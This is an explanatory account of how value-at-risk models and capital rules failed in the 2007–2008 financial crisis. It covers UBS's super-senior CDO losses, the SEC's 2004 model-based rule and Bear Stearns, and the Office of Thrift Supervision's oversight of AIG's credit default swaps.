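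UBS's investment bank created CDOs and sold most of their tranches, but super-senior tranches paid too little interest to attract many buyers, so UBS kept them. Its high credit rating let it borrow cheaply enough to earn a small margin on each tranche, but it needed an enormous amount of them to make the business worthwhile. By the time the crisis began, it held $50 billion of them. UBS had written down $42.8 billion by mid-2008, about half of it ($21.7 billion) on super-senior tranches.

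UBS's VaR showed almost none of this danger. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had relied too heavily on the tranches' AAA rating, and that its risk measures reflected this. UBS regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so its main internal risk reports left them out. Most of its business lines had no limit on the face amount they could hold. UBS also needed little regulatory capital for the positions under its VaR model because their ratings were so high. The Commission described this as normal international practice.

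The Commission did not explain exactly how the rating entered the model, though a price history chosen by rating would have had this effect. Whatever the mechanism, the low VaR came largely from the AAA rating, so a supervisor who saw both had less evidence that the tranches were safe than it appeared.

Hedges concealed much of the remaining risk. UBS subtracted hedged positions from the exposure it reported to senior managers, even when the hedge covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. If it held $100 million of super-senior tranches with this kind of hedge, the reports would show no exposure. UBS's super-senior write-downs equaled 43% of its $50 billion position. At that rate, the bank would lose about $40 million on the $100 million after the hedge paid out. UBS also bought protection from specialist bond insurers, which were more likely to fail if the CDOs they insured lost value.

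The ten-day period in the capital rule assumes that a bank can sell or hedge its positions fairly quickly. UBS's traders believed they could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice. The bank also kept about $30 billion of spare cash in highly rated asset-backed securities, which it thought it could sell within a month. It could not, and wrote off $1.99 billion on them.

UBS's internal auditors had told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could disappear suddenly and leave the AAA tranche exposed. The committee requested a detailed analysis, but the results arrived only after the crisis had started. From early 2007 the bank's researchers were asking whether models or the ABX index valued subprime securities correctly, but even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer losses.

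UBS had no exceedances from 1998 until the third quarter of 2007, when it had 16, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. An accurate model would have produced about 20 before that quarter. Having none was therefore a sign that something was wrong with the estimates, but it looked like prudence, and the American table would have given UBS the lowest multiplier throughout. Sixteen exceedances would have moved UBS to the highest multiplier, raising the VaR-based charge by a third. The increase would have made little difference to the charge for tranches that the bank considered VaR neutral.

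The Swiss Federal Banking Commission blamed UBS's losses on cheap internal funding, an ambitious growth plan and optimistic stress tests, as well as VaR. The commission had supervised UBS itself, which may help explain why it insisted that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would develop. Yet UBS had repeatedly discussed a firm limit on its balance sheet and did not introduce one until mid-2007. Such a limit would have restrained the super-senior business regardless of the ratings and model results.

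### Five American banks before and after June 2007

O'Brien and Szerszen, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether VaR had also failed at American banks. They compared the daily VaR of five large banks with their daily trading results, mostly from the early 2000s through the crisis. They did not name the banks, and they dated the start of the crisis to June 2007.

| | Before June 2007 | Crisis, three better banks | Crisis, two worse banks |
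| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days with an exceedance (1% expected) | close to zero at most banks | 2.7% to 4% | 5% and 10% |
| Average VaR, compared with the loss actually exceeded on 1% of days | about twice as large | 40% to 70% | 30% or less |

Before the crisis, the banks' VaRs were too high, partly because trading results included fees and interest, which offset some losses, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. During the crisis, the estimates were far too low, and the days when losses exceeded VaR came in clusters. A bank whose losses exceeded VaR on 10% of trading days would have about 25 such days a year, but the 1996 table stopped at ten.

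Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exceedance rates not significantly different from 1%. By a simple count, their models would have seemed to work well, although nearly all the exceedances happened during the crisis.

The banks' trading results became much more volatile soon after June 2007, but their average VaR rose only slowly until late 2008. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' VaRs with benchmarks calculated from past trading results. One benchmark used historical simulation and also adjusted slowly. Others used GARCH, a family of statistical models in which a large gain or loss quickly raises the forecast of future volatility. Losses also exceeded the GARCH benchmarks too often in the crisis, but less often than they exceeded the banks' VaRs, and without the same clustering.

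The banks' models were still useful. They predicted the size of the next day's gain or loss better than the benchmarks did, at least at the three better banks during the crisis. A likely reason is that the banks knew their current positions, while the benchmarks relied on the results of positions the banks might already have sold. GARCH also overreacted to single bad days, and because it used only total trading results, it could not show which positions were risky. This supports the regulators' main argument from 1996, that a bank has information about its portfolio that an outside formula lacks.

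Later work suggests that banks could have used models that were based on current positions and also responded quickly to changes in volatility. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) recommended such models in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk before, during and after the financial crisis*, which found that bank VaRs became too high again after the crisis. Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, studied seven large international banks and also found that simple GARCH models easily beat the banks' own estimates. In their sample, however, some banks reported VaRs that were too high during the crisis while others had too many exceedances, so not all banks adjusted slowly.

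Supervisors could have known about the clustering years earlier. In 2002, O'Brien and another economist, Jeremy Berkowitz, published a study of six large American banks from 1998 to 2000. The banks' VaRs were generally too high, but their exceedances clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

### The warnings about common models

Daníelsson and colleagues submitted a broader objection to the Basel Committee in May 2001, as it prepared its next capital standard. They argued that VaR models treat market risk like the weather, as if forecasts had no effect on it, even though market prices change when people act on forecasts. In calm periods, some firms buy while others sell, and the effects roughly cancel out. In a crisis, firms with similar models may all sell, driving prices down and prompting more sales.

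They argued that VaR-based capital requirements could make this worse by removing potential buyers. Without the requirements, firms that are comfortable with risk can buy when nervous firms sell. If all of them face a VaR limit, falling prices and rising volatility may leave even the risk-tolerant firms unable to buy. In simulations by some of the same researchers, VaR regulation made prices fall further and could cause market collapses that would not otherwise have happened.

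Avinash Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, had reached a similar conclusion, starting from investors' tendency to copy each other. In his account, a small rise in volatility pushes some banks over their risk limits. Their selling raises volatility further, which pushes more banks over their limits. He calculated that the financial system had been in crisis for 40 of the 120 months of the 1990s, and blamed the combination of herding and risk limits.

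The historical examples are less conclusive than the theory. Daníelsson and colleagues described how the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen over two days in October 1998, as banks and hedge funds abandoned the same trade. They also cited the 1987 stock market crash, when many investors were following the same hedging strategy. Both episodes show that similar strategies can be dangerous, but the 1987 crash happened before banks used VaR, and the yen trade might have collapsed even without VaR limits.

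Another reply to the critics is that the 1996 rule did not impose one model. Banks could choose their method, market factors and length of history, so their estimates were likely to differ somewhat. A standard formula would have given identical portfolios identical capital requirements, which might have made banks behave even more alike. But every bank had to use the same probability and ten-day period, and historical simulation was popular across the industry.

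O'Brien and Szerszen found that the five banks' VaRs moved together much more closely in the crisis than before it, as the critics would expect. But the VaRs rose together over months, and they would have to jump when markets do to cause a sudden wave of forced sales. The two economists therefore doubted that VaR had produced the strong feedback that the critics' theory predicts. They also cited work by Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin, who argued that even a delayed link between VaR and market volatility makes banks take more risk in good times and less in bad ones.

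The evidence is stronger for a problem that developed before anyone had to sell. Low volatility reduces VaR, which lets a bank hold larger positions with the same capital. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, a later paper by Daníelsson, Shin and Jean-Pierre Zigrand, argues that this extra trading can keep volatility low for a while but make extreme losses larger when they come. UBS was still adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, and its managers were considering a request for higher risk limits to hold more.

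In the same submission, Daníelsson and colleagues had objected to the Basel Committee's plan to rely on credit rating agencies. They argued that the agencies were unregulated, gave inconsistent assessments of the same borrowers and produced estimates whose quality outsiders could barely observe. Six months later, the American bank regulators adopted the ratings-based approach.

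## The SEC's 2004 model-based rule for investment banks

In June 2004 the SEC let the largest securities firms calculate capital with their own VaR models, as big banks had done since 1998. A broker-dealer that took this option also had to let the SEC supervise its whole corporate group, under what became the Consolidated Supervised Entity program. All five big investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Critics later claimed that the rule had lifted a 12-to-1 limit on leverage and so allowed these firms to go above 30 to 1.

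### Fixed deductions under the older rule

The older net capital rule aimed to leave a failing broker-dealer with enough liquid assets to pay its customers and close in an orderly way. A firm started with its capital and subtracted a haircut, a fixed percentage of each security's value. Lee Pickard, a former SEC division director who helped design the rule, cites haircuts of 7% on debt with five to ten years to maturity and 4.5% on ten-year US government bonds in American Banker's *SEC Exemption That Fanned Crisis Remains on the Books*.

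If a security had no "ready market", the haircut was 100%. A ready market was one where independent bids and offers gave a seller a price almost instantly. A firm could still own a bond that was hard to sell, but the bond added nothing to its regulatory capital.

According to Pickard, the haircuts also discouraged a firm from building a huge position in one kind of security. Supporters of the new method thought that models would reflect a large firm's varied risks more accurately than a fixed schedule.

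### The model-based alternative

The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) limited the use of models to broker-dealers with at least $1 billion of "tentative" net capital, which is capital before the deductions for market and credit risk, and at least $500 million after those deductions. For positions that the SEC had approved for modelling, the firm replaced the haircut with its ten-day 99% VaR, multiplied by at least three. The bank regulators had chosen the same settings in 1996. Firms could also use models for the credit risk on their derivatives, which is the risk that the other party to a contract fails to pay.

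The SEC had proposed a more cautious version in October 2003 and received 20 comment letters. Most of them supported the idea, though one questioned using models to lower capital requirements and some doubted that the SEC had the legal authority. The final rule was looser in several ways:

| Provision | Proposal, October 2003 | Final rule, June 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities with no ready market | Outside VaR models unless the SEC made an exception | Eligible if the firm showed that its model captured their risks |
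| Introduction of VaR models | In stages over at least 18 months | As soon as the SEC approved them |
| Extra charge on total unsecured derivatives exposure | On the amount above 15% of tentative net capital | On the amount above 50% |
| Duty to warn the SEC | No $5 billion threshold | When tentative net capital fell below $5 billion |

The change for securities with no ready market mattered most for mortgage tranches. The firms conceded that such securities might not have enough price history to be modelled accurately, but they wanted the chance to show that their models could handle them, and the SEC agreed. It expected deductions to fall "substantially" under the new method and acknowledged that counting these securities as capital would weaken the rule's liquidity standards. In return, it added requirements that included the $5 billion warning level.

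### One mortgage tranche under both methods

Suppose a broker-dealer owns a $100 million investment-grade mortgage tranche with seven years to maturity. In a calm market, the firm's model estimates a ten-day VaR of $600,000 for the tranche, including the risk specific to that security.

| | Older rule | 2004 alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tranche has a ready market | $7 million | $1.8 million |
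| Tranche has no ready market | $100 million | $1.8 million |

The model-based charge would reach $7 million only if ten-day VaR rose to $2.33 million, almost four times the calm-market figure. A VaR based on several quiet years of prices would rise to that level only slowly. If the model left out risks specific to the tranche, the SEC could add a deduction, but it set the amount case by case.

The older rule also had a serious drawback. If the market for the tranche disappeared, the deduction jumped from $7 million to $100 million, possibly in the middle of a crisis. A firm that feared this would either hold much more capital than the minimum or avoid securities that might stop trading. The 2004 method removed the jump, but this also removed a good reason to be careful about buying such securities.

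### Why the firms joined, and what the SEC received

An American firm without the group-wide supervisor that European law required faced extra capital charges in Europe or had to set up a separate European holding company. A 2008 audit by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities*, attributes the firms' decision to this requirement and the rule's lower capital charges.

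The SEC's *Supervised Investment Bank Holding Companies* (2004), which took effect on the same day as the model-based rule, created a separate voluntary scheme for group supervision that left the broker-dealer's capital rule, and so its capital charges, unchanged. The SEC hoped that foreign regulators would accept this form of supervision too. Most groups that owned an insured bank or a thrift, including Merrill Lynch, could not use it. But a firm that was eligible for both schemes and only wanted to satisfy European regulators had little need of the model-based one, so the capital savings were probably a real attraction.

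In return, the SEC could monitor companies it had not supervised before. The parent had to maintain a risk-management system for the whole group and report on its finances monthly, quarterly and annually. SEC staff could examine the parent and any affiliate that had no other main regulator. Citigroup and JPMorgan, whose parent companies the Federal Reserve supervised, also used the new method for their broker-dealers.

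The parent also had to calculate its capital every month along the lines of the Basel Committee's standard. It added up three amounts:

- for market risk, VaR multiplied by at least three;
- for credit risk, each exposure multiplied by a risk weight and then by 8%;
- for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, an amount that the simplest method set at 15% of average annual revenue after interest costs.

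In the SEC's proposal for broker-dealers, the other party's credit rating determined the risk weight on a derivatives exposure, which ranged from 20% to 150%. An exposure of $100 million therefore required $1.6 million in capital at the best ratings and $12 million at the worst. The final rule also let firms apply to calculate the weights themselves, and to produce their own ratings for parties that no NRSRO had rated. The parent company's capital calculation offered similar choices. The SEC thus relied on ratings and firms' models, as the bank supervisors did, but left even more room for firms' own estimates.

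The program required the parent's capital to be at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the Federal Reserve's standard for a "well-capitalized" bank holding company. But the parent could ask to count some ordinary long-term debt as capital for up to three years, with a possible extension of two more. The Basel standard counted long-term debt only if it was subordinated, meaning its holders would be repaid after other creditors. The SEC allowed the exception because replacing so much debt at once would have been expensive and might have disrupted markets.

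### Bear Stearns met the requirements and collapsed

Bear Stearns joined the program in November 2005 and was its smallest member. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that it was short of cash, and lenders stopped renewing even loans backed by collateral. On 16 March JPMorgan agreed to buy the firm, with financing from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

According to Bear's own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, the firm met the capital requirements throughout, including in its final week. It also met the program's liquidity requirement. The SEC expected Bear to hold at least $5 billion of cash and easily sold securities, and by early March 2008 it had about $21 billion.

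The liquidity requirement was that a firm be able to survive for a year without unsecured borrowing, but the firm could assume that lenders would still accept good collateral in a crisis. Bear was less confident of this, and from November 2006 it worked on securing firm commitments from lenders. It also ran a 60-day stress test that did not assume secured funding would be available.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox told the Senate in April 2008 that Bear Stearns had been well capitalized but had suffered a crisis of confidence. He cited lenders' refusal to make it short-term loans even against agency securities worth more than the loan. A lender with collateral that good has little reason to worry about the borrower's capital, so the refusals support his claim of a crisis of confidence.

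The SEC Office of Inspector General thought it entirely possible that Bear Stearns's thin capital had first made lenders nervous. By March 2008 a recent ten-year Bear bond was yielding 4.6 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, up from 3.62 points when Bear issued it. Investors in its unsecured debt, who had no collateral, were clearly worried. Bear raised no new capital in 2007 or 2008. Albert Kyle, a finance professor who advised the auditors, found no evidence that the SEC had pressed it to do so before March 2008. Under Basel's newer standard, supervisors were supposed to demand more than the minimum from riskier firms, but Kyle thought the SEC staff acted as if they had no mandate to ask for more once the capital ratio was above 10%.

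Bear's total assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a 3% fall in the assets' value would have wiped out the equity. If the 10% ratio had used the same measure of capital, Bear could have met it only if its risk-weighted assets were at most about 30% of its total assets. The firm therefore looked sound largely because its risk weights and VaR were low. Banks also had to meet a leverage ratio that did not depend on risk estimates, but the SEC's program had no such requirement.

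### What the SEC knew about Bear's mortgages

Staff in the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets, which ran the program, knew even before Bear Stearns joined that the firm's holdings of mortgage securities had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that the division made no effort to limit those holdings.

The division also knew of weaknesses in how Bear measured mortgage risk. In 2006 the firm's risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives, although its business was increasingly concentrated in mortgages. They were understaffed and lost key people at critical times. The staff who checked the models sat at the same desk as the traders, which helped the two groups communicate but made it harder for the checkers to be independent. Kyle concluded that a review of the mortgage models, which should have taken place before February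 2007, was still unfinished when the firm collapsed.

Bear's VaR models also left out the risk that investors would demand higher yields on private-label securities backed by prime and near-prime home loans, which would push down the securities' prices. The 2004 rule relied on VaR to replace the haircuts, but Bear's models did not cover one of the main ways these securities could lose money.

The VaR figures were not much use inside Bear either, and the firm used them more for reporting to regulators than for managing risk. Traders and risk managers used different models, so the VaR that the SEC received reflected different risks from those the traders thought they were taking. One argument for the 2004 rule had been that a firm would calculate its capital with the same tools it used to run its business, but at Bear the SEC was partly relying on numbers that the traders did not use.

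Stress tests could have filled some of the gap. In 2005 Bear showed the SEC proposed scenarios, mostly about home loans, but Kyle found no evidence that the firm ran them or discussed them with the SEC before 2007. In mid-2006, SEC staff looked into problems at a Bear subsidiary and, in Kyle's opinion, identified precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis. They did not push Bear to add a collapse of the subprime market to its scenarios or to cut its exposure. Bear began including changes in house prices in its mortgage models only in late 2007, when its mortgage assets were already hard to sell.

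Kyle also questioned the capital charges on Bear's loans to its own hedge funds. Two of the funds collapsed in June 2007 after losses on subprime mortgages, and Bear had lent heavily to one of them against mortgage securities. If Bear had lent $100 against securities worth $100 to a fund with no other assets, a fall in their value to $80 would have cost Bear $20, just as if it had owned them, but any gain would have gone to the fund's investors. Kyle argued that Bear therefore needed at least as much capital for such a loan as for owning the securities outright. He thought it might have been using less, and he found no sign that the SEC had pushed for significantly more.

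### Gaps inside the SEC

The program had about 25 staff before Bear's collapse, and Cox later asked for 40. The SEC approved four of the five investment banks, including Bear, before its inspectors had finished checking them. The rule required outside auditors to report on each firm's risk controls, but the division let the firms' internal auditors do so instead, apparently without the authority to change the requirement.

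In March 2007 Cox moved responsibility for inspecting most of the parent companies from a separate inspections office to the division. The division assumed that the inspections office would still follow up on problems it had already found, but the inspections office thought this was no longer its job. As a result, at least one problem at Bear did not get proper follow-up, even though both offices had looked at the firm.

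The division accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The three it rejected concerned checking firms' crisis communication plans, revisiting old inspection findings, and finishing inspections before approving firms. It said it had discussed the inspectors' concerns with the firms and was comfortable with their answers, and that the old findings were not material.

More broadly, the SEC argued that neither its program nor any other regulatory model had considered that lenders might refuse high-quality collateral. It also said that Bear Stearns's stress tests were in line with industry practice, and that the whole banking sector had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of negligence, but it also implies that the SEC had no independent view of mortgage risk. It doesn't explain why staff who had noticed Bear's growing mortgage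 concentration did nothing to limit it.

The audit did not try to establish why Bear collapsed, and the SEC Office of Inspector General said it had no specific evidence that any of these failings had directly contributed to the collapse. The audit provides much stronger evidence of what the staff knew than of whether the firm would have survived if they had acted.

### Did the rule lift a leverage limit?

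The older rule gave a broker-dealer two options, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. It could keep its debt below 15 times its net capital, or it could hold net capital of at least 2% of its "aggregate debit items" (mostly money its customers owed it), with a minimum of $250,000. Under the 2% test, a firm with $50 billion of these items needed $1 billion of net capital, whether its own debts were $15 billion or $150 billion. Firms that chose this test therefore had no debt-to-capital limit for the SEC to remove, and the text of the older rule does not support the popular story about a 12-to-1 limit.

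The 15-to-1 and 33-to-1 ratios also measure different things. The first compared a broker-dealer's debt with its net capital after haircuts, while the second compared Bear's total assets with its shareholders' equity. The older rule applied to the broker-dealer and did not cap the leverage of the parent company and its unregulated affiliates. The 2004 program added a weak capital requirement for the group. The audit makes the two ratios easy to confuse because it describes the old ratio, notes that the new program had no leverage limit, and then says that Bear was highly leveraged "as a result".

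Pickard's better argument against the rule is about haircuts. A 7% haircut requires $7 million of capital for $100 million of tranches, so a firm can hold about 14 times its capital. With the $1.8 million charge in the earlier example, it can hold about 55 times its capital. For a tranche with no ready market, the older rule required capital equal to the tranche's full value. The 2004 rule therefore let a broker-dealer hold far more mortgage securities on the same capital, even though it did not lift a 12-to-1 limit.

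It is harder to say how much this raised the leverage of the whole group. That depends partly on where each firm kept its tranches, because those in unregulated affiliates had never been subject to the haircuts. A single ratio from shortly before Bear's collapse also cannot show that the groups had been less leveraged before 2004. Pickard writes only that the models "presumably" allowed the firms to build their positions, and he helped design the rule he is defending. The inspector general's report quotes his earlier criticism of the SEC, so the two sources are not fully independent on this point.

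### The method outlived the program

In July 2008 Cox asked Congress to make supervision of investment banks mandatory. He wanted the SEC to have explicit power to set capital and liquidity standards for the parent companies and to restrict a weakening firm's business, even by making it sell divisions.

On 15 September, before Congress had acted, Lehman announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch. Six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, subject to a short waiting period. These changes would leave the program with no investment banks to supervise, and Cox announced its end that month.

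The SEC stopped supervising the parent companies but kept the capital method. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, Pickard reported in American Banker that six of the largest broker-dealers were still using their own models under the 2004 rule, while about 5,000 others were using the older rule.

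## The thrift regulator and AIG

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman filed for bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend up to $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion of assets. AIG had sold protection on super-senior tranches of mortgage CDOs, and on even larger pools of loans that belonged mainly to European banks. A bank that bought this protection could hold less capital under its own supervisor's rules. The risk moved to AIG, whose supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), set no fixed capital requirement for the group.

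### How the OTS came to supervise an insurer

AIG came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) because it owned a small savings bank. *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010) is the agency's own account, given to the Congressional Oversight Panel, Congress's watchdog for the financial rescue. The OTS granted the bank's charter in 1999, and the bank opened in 2000. By law, any company that owned a thrift was a thrift holding company, so the OTS, which usually supervised home lenders such as Washington Mutual, became the supervisor of the whole AIG group. The thrift held 0.14% of AIG's assets, according to the panel's report, *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government’s Exit Strategy* (2010).

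| Part of AIG | Who supervised it |
| --- | --- |
| Parent company | OTS |
| American insurance companies | State regulators, with Texas coordinating work on the life insurers |
| Foreign insurance companies | Regulators in each country |
| Banque AIG, a French bank | French bank regulator |
| AIG Financial Products, based in London | OTS, as part of the group |

AIG Financial Products, which sold the protection, was not a licensed insurer and no state regulated it, according to a state regulator's statement in Insurance Journal (2009). European supervisors mostly left it to the OTS. In January 2007 the French bank regulator accepted OTS supervision as equivalent to the group-wide supervision that European law required. The decision exempted the unit from British and European oversight except where its business affected Banque AIG. Finn pointed out that it gave the OTS no new powers.

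The law directed the OTS to keep the rest of the group from harming the thrift. The OTS relied on the work of state and foreign regulators for AIG's insurers, and never used its power to demand more information about the insurers. But it had no other regulator to rely on for AIG Financial Products. It began targeted reviews of the unit in 2004, and in March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in the unit's stress testing and credit risk management.

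### Swaps that reduced banks' capital requirements

AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps that paid out only if losses on a pool of assets reached the super-senior tranche. AIG guaranteed all the unit's obligations, so buyers relied on AIG's own credit rating, which was AAA until 2005. The figures for the end of 2007 come from AIG's *Conference Call Credit Presentation Financial Results for the Year*, a set of slides for investors.

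| Purpose and assets | Size of the pools | AIG's exposure | Transactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital relief: corporate loans | $306.0 billion | $229.6 billion | 58 |
| Capital relief: European home loans | $182.8 billion | $149.1 billion | 35 |
| Other swaps on corporate debt | $87.3 billion | $70.4 billion | 36 |
| CDOs, mostly with subprime collateral | $110.1 billion | $78.2 billion | 116 |

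The difference between the two dollar columns is presumably the size of the slices that would take losses before AIG did. For the CDOs, the difference was 29% of the pools.

The capital-relief swaps came to $379 billion, or 72% of the total. In the Congressional Oversight Panel's example, a European bank has $1 billion of loans and needs $80 million of capital. It divides the pool into an $80 million junior tranche and a $920 million senior tranche, and buys protection on the senior tranche from Banque AIG. Under the Basel Committee's 1988 standard, a claim on a bank had a lower risk weight than a corporate loan. At a weight of 20%, the capital required for the senior tranche falls from $73.6 million to $14.7 million. The bank can use part of the saving for AIG's fee and the rest to support more lending.

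Banque AIG passed the risk on to AIG Financial Products through a matching contract. The European bank's required capital therefore fell, but AIG Financial Products faced no capital charge on its swaps. Edward Liddy, who ran AIG after the rescue, called these deals a "balance sheet rental".

The capital-relief swaps did not bring AIG down. By mid-September 2008 it had posted less than $500 million of collateral on them. The New York Fed worried about the European banks that had bought the swaps, because an AIG bankruptcy would have left them with unprotected loans and higher capital requirements during a panic. The banks would have needed about $18 billion more capital if the risk weights had returned to 100% for corporate loans and 50% for home loans. The swaps had become hard to get rid of, and AIG still had $192.6 billion of them outstanding in March 2009.

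### A model of credit losses

AIG Financial Products sold its first swap on a mixed-asset CDO in 2004. In December 2005 it decided to stop covering CDOs with subprime collateral because it thought lending standards had deteriorated. According to Finn, it already had $80 billion of obligations and commitments by then. It made no serious attempt to hedge or reduce them, and some CDO managers could still replace old collateral with newer, worse loans. Other firms did not share AIG's view of the market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that as AIG withdrew, securities firms began to keep more of the super-senior risk from their own deals.

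AIG used a model to estimate the highest credit losses it expected on each portfolio, then negotiated to pay only if losses passed an even higher level. Until June 2007, the model showed only a remote chance of loss, even in its worst case. That August, Joseph Cassano, the head of the unit that made these deals, told investors that he could not reasonably imagine "losing $1 in any of those transactions".

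The model did not cover what AIG might have to pay before any credit loss occurred. Many buyers could demand cash as collateral. The amount depended on the CDO's market value and credit rating, and on AIG's own rating. Suppose AIG has protected a $100 million tranche, and the buyer can demand cash for any fall in its price beyond $8 million. If the price drops to $70 million, AIG must hand over $22 million, even though the tranche has made every payment due. If a downgrade of AIG then reduces the $8 million allowance to $4 million, AIG must hand over another $4 million. Paying out so much cash makes a further downgrade more likely.

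After a review in early 2007, the OTS recommended that AIG revisit the model's assumptions because the subprime market was deteriorating. Finn defended the OTS by saying that rating agencies and AIG's auditor had generally found the assumptions acceptable. This is weak reassurance, because the rating agencies had themselves misjudged how often mortgage tranches would fail together. Even with a perfect forecast of credit losses, the OTS would not have known how much cash AIG might need the following month.

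### The collateral calls

By the summer of 2007, Goldman Sachs held $21 billion of AIG's swaps, according to HousingWire. That July it made the first large demand for collateral. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011) puts the demand at almost $2 billion. AIG disputed Goldman's prices and posted $450 million on 10 August. CDOs traded so little that AIG could argue for a while that low prices reflected a shortage of buyers rather than the quality of the bonds.

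That argument became harder to defend late in 2007, as the rating agencies downgraded CDOs and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported huge losses. On 5 December Cassano told investors that the swaps had lost an estimated $1.5 billion in value. A staff summary for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *The 12/5/07 Representation that there was a $1.5 billion Estimated Unrealized Valuation* (2010), shows that one calculation behind this estimate included two adjustments worth $4.3 billion, nearly three times the loss he reported.

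In February 2008 AIG reported that its swaps had lost about $11.5 billion in value in 2007, and its auditor found a "material weakness" in how it valued them. AIG still expected most of this loss to reverse over time. In a letter of 10 March, quoted in Mother Jones' *Why AIG Went Down* (2008), the OTS told AIG that its valuations "lacked the accuracy and granularity" needed to understand the effect on its accounts. The OTS also lowered its supervisory rating of the group that month.

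AIG raised $20 billion of new capital in May, but the collateral calls kept growing. The figures here are running totals for the CDO swaps. The August figure is the June total plus the $5.9 billion that AIG reported posting in July and August.

| Date | Collateral posted |
| --- | --- |
| March 2008 | about $7 billion |
| June 2008 | about $13 billion |
| End of August 2008 | about $19 billion |
| End of September 2008 | about $32 billion |

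Even then, the OTS was less worried about AIG than the New York Fed was. At a meeting in August, OTS officials said they were "generally comfortable" with AIG's liquidity and confident that it could raise money if necessary, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. That month, Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, wrote that AIG seemed to need substantial long-term funds.

On Friday 12 September AIG told Federal Reserve officials that its parent company had $8 billion of cash. It might have to pay out $18.6 billion over the following week if the agencies downgraded it. On Monday all three did, and S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches, from AA- to A-. The New York Fed stepped in the next day.

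AIG insisted that its mortgage positions were "money good", meaning they would eventually pay in full. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) followed the securities until October 2014 and found that a number of them had lost principal. The Lowy Institute, summarising the paper, put the losses on the securities behind the swaps at $10 billion or more. This was a serious credit loss, and the head of the business had said he could not imagine losing a dollar, but it was much less than the $33 billion fall in value that AIG had recorded by September 2008. The model was wrong about credit losses, and the risks it left out cost AIG far more cash in 2008.

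### What the OTS and the two inquiries concluded

Scott Polakoff, the acting director of the OTS, told Congress in March 2009 that his agency had not foreseen how concentrated AIG's risks were. He said it should have directed AIG to stop selling the swaps and start reducing the portfolio before December 2005. He also admitted that the OTS had not fully assessed the swaps' exposure to falling market prices or to a downgrade of AIG, according to *OTS admits fault in AIG oversight*, a report relayed by Consumer Watchdog. The model that the OTS was reviewing did not account for these risks either.

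A year later Finn put more weight on the law, arguing that credit default swaps were unregulated and that Congress had told the OTS to protect thrifts, not holding companies or the financial system. The OTS did protect AIG's thrift. In September 2008 it barred the thrift from dealing with other AIG companies without OTS clearance and restricted payments to the parent.

But Finn's argument is hard to reconcile with Polakoff's admission, since an agency that should have ordered AIG to stop must have had some power to do so. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that the OTS had both the power and the duty to make AIG curb its risks, and called its actions "too little, too late". The panel also doubted that any supervisor could have prevented a build-up of risk that AIG's own managers did not understand. That may be too generous to the OTS, because AIG Financial Products had seen enough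 by late 2005 to stop covering new subprime CDOs. A supervisor that asked why it had stopped could have pressed it about the $80 billion it already covered.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed AIG's failure on the company's poor risk management, the deregulation of derivatives and the company's selection of a weak regulator, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011). The commission suggested that events might have been different if states had regulated the swaps as insurance, because AIG would have needed adequate reserves and could not have signed contracts that required collateral.

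Removing the collateral calls would certainly have helped, but insurance regulation alone might not have kept AIG out of mortgage CDOs. Ambac and MBIA, two specialist bond insurers under state supervision, are also on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's list of the firms with the greatest CDO losses. AIG opened its thrift four years before it sold its first swap on a mixed-asset CDO, so it cannot have chosen the OTS with that trade in mind, although it may have wanted a lenient supervisor.

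### Securities lending under the state regulators

McDonald and Paulson argue that most accounts of AIG give too little attention to a second business, in which its life insurers lent out bonds, mostly to banks and securities firms, and took cash as collateral. This is normally low-risk because the lender keeps the cash somewhere safe until the borrower wants it back. AIG instead used much of it to buy long-dated mortgage securities. At the end of 2007, 65% of the cash was in assets that depended directly or indirectly on house prices and mortgage defaults, although nearly all the bond loans lasted only a month.

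The securities lending program lost about $21 billion in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion for the swaps. When borrowers asked for their cash back, AIG could not sell the mortgage securities at an acceptable price. On 15 September alone it had to return $5.2 billion. McDonald and Paulson conclude that both businesses played important roles in AIG's near-failure, and that the lending losses threatened the life insurers' capital. Being under another regulator's rules therefore did not protect AIG's insurers from mortgage risk.

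State regulators replied that they had the program under control. It had shrunk from $76 billion at its peak to $58 billion by September 2008, and they blamed the final run on public alarm about AIG Financial Products. Michael Moriarty of the New York insurance department said that some insurers would have taken losses, but that the insurers and their parent had enough assets to keep every insurer solvent. The Congressional Oversight Panel pointed out that the parent also needed its assets for the swaps.

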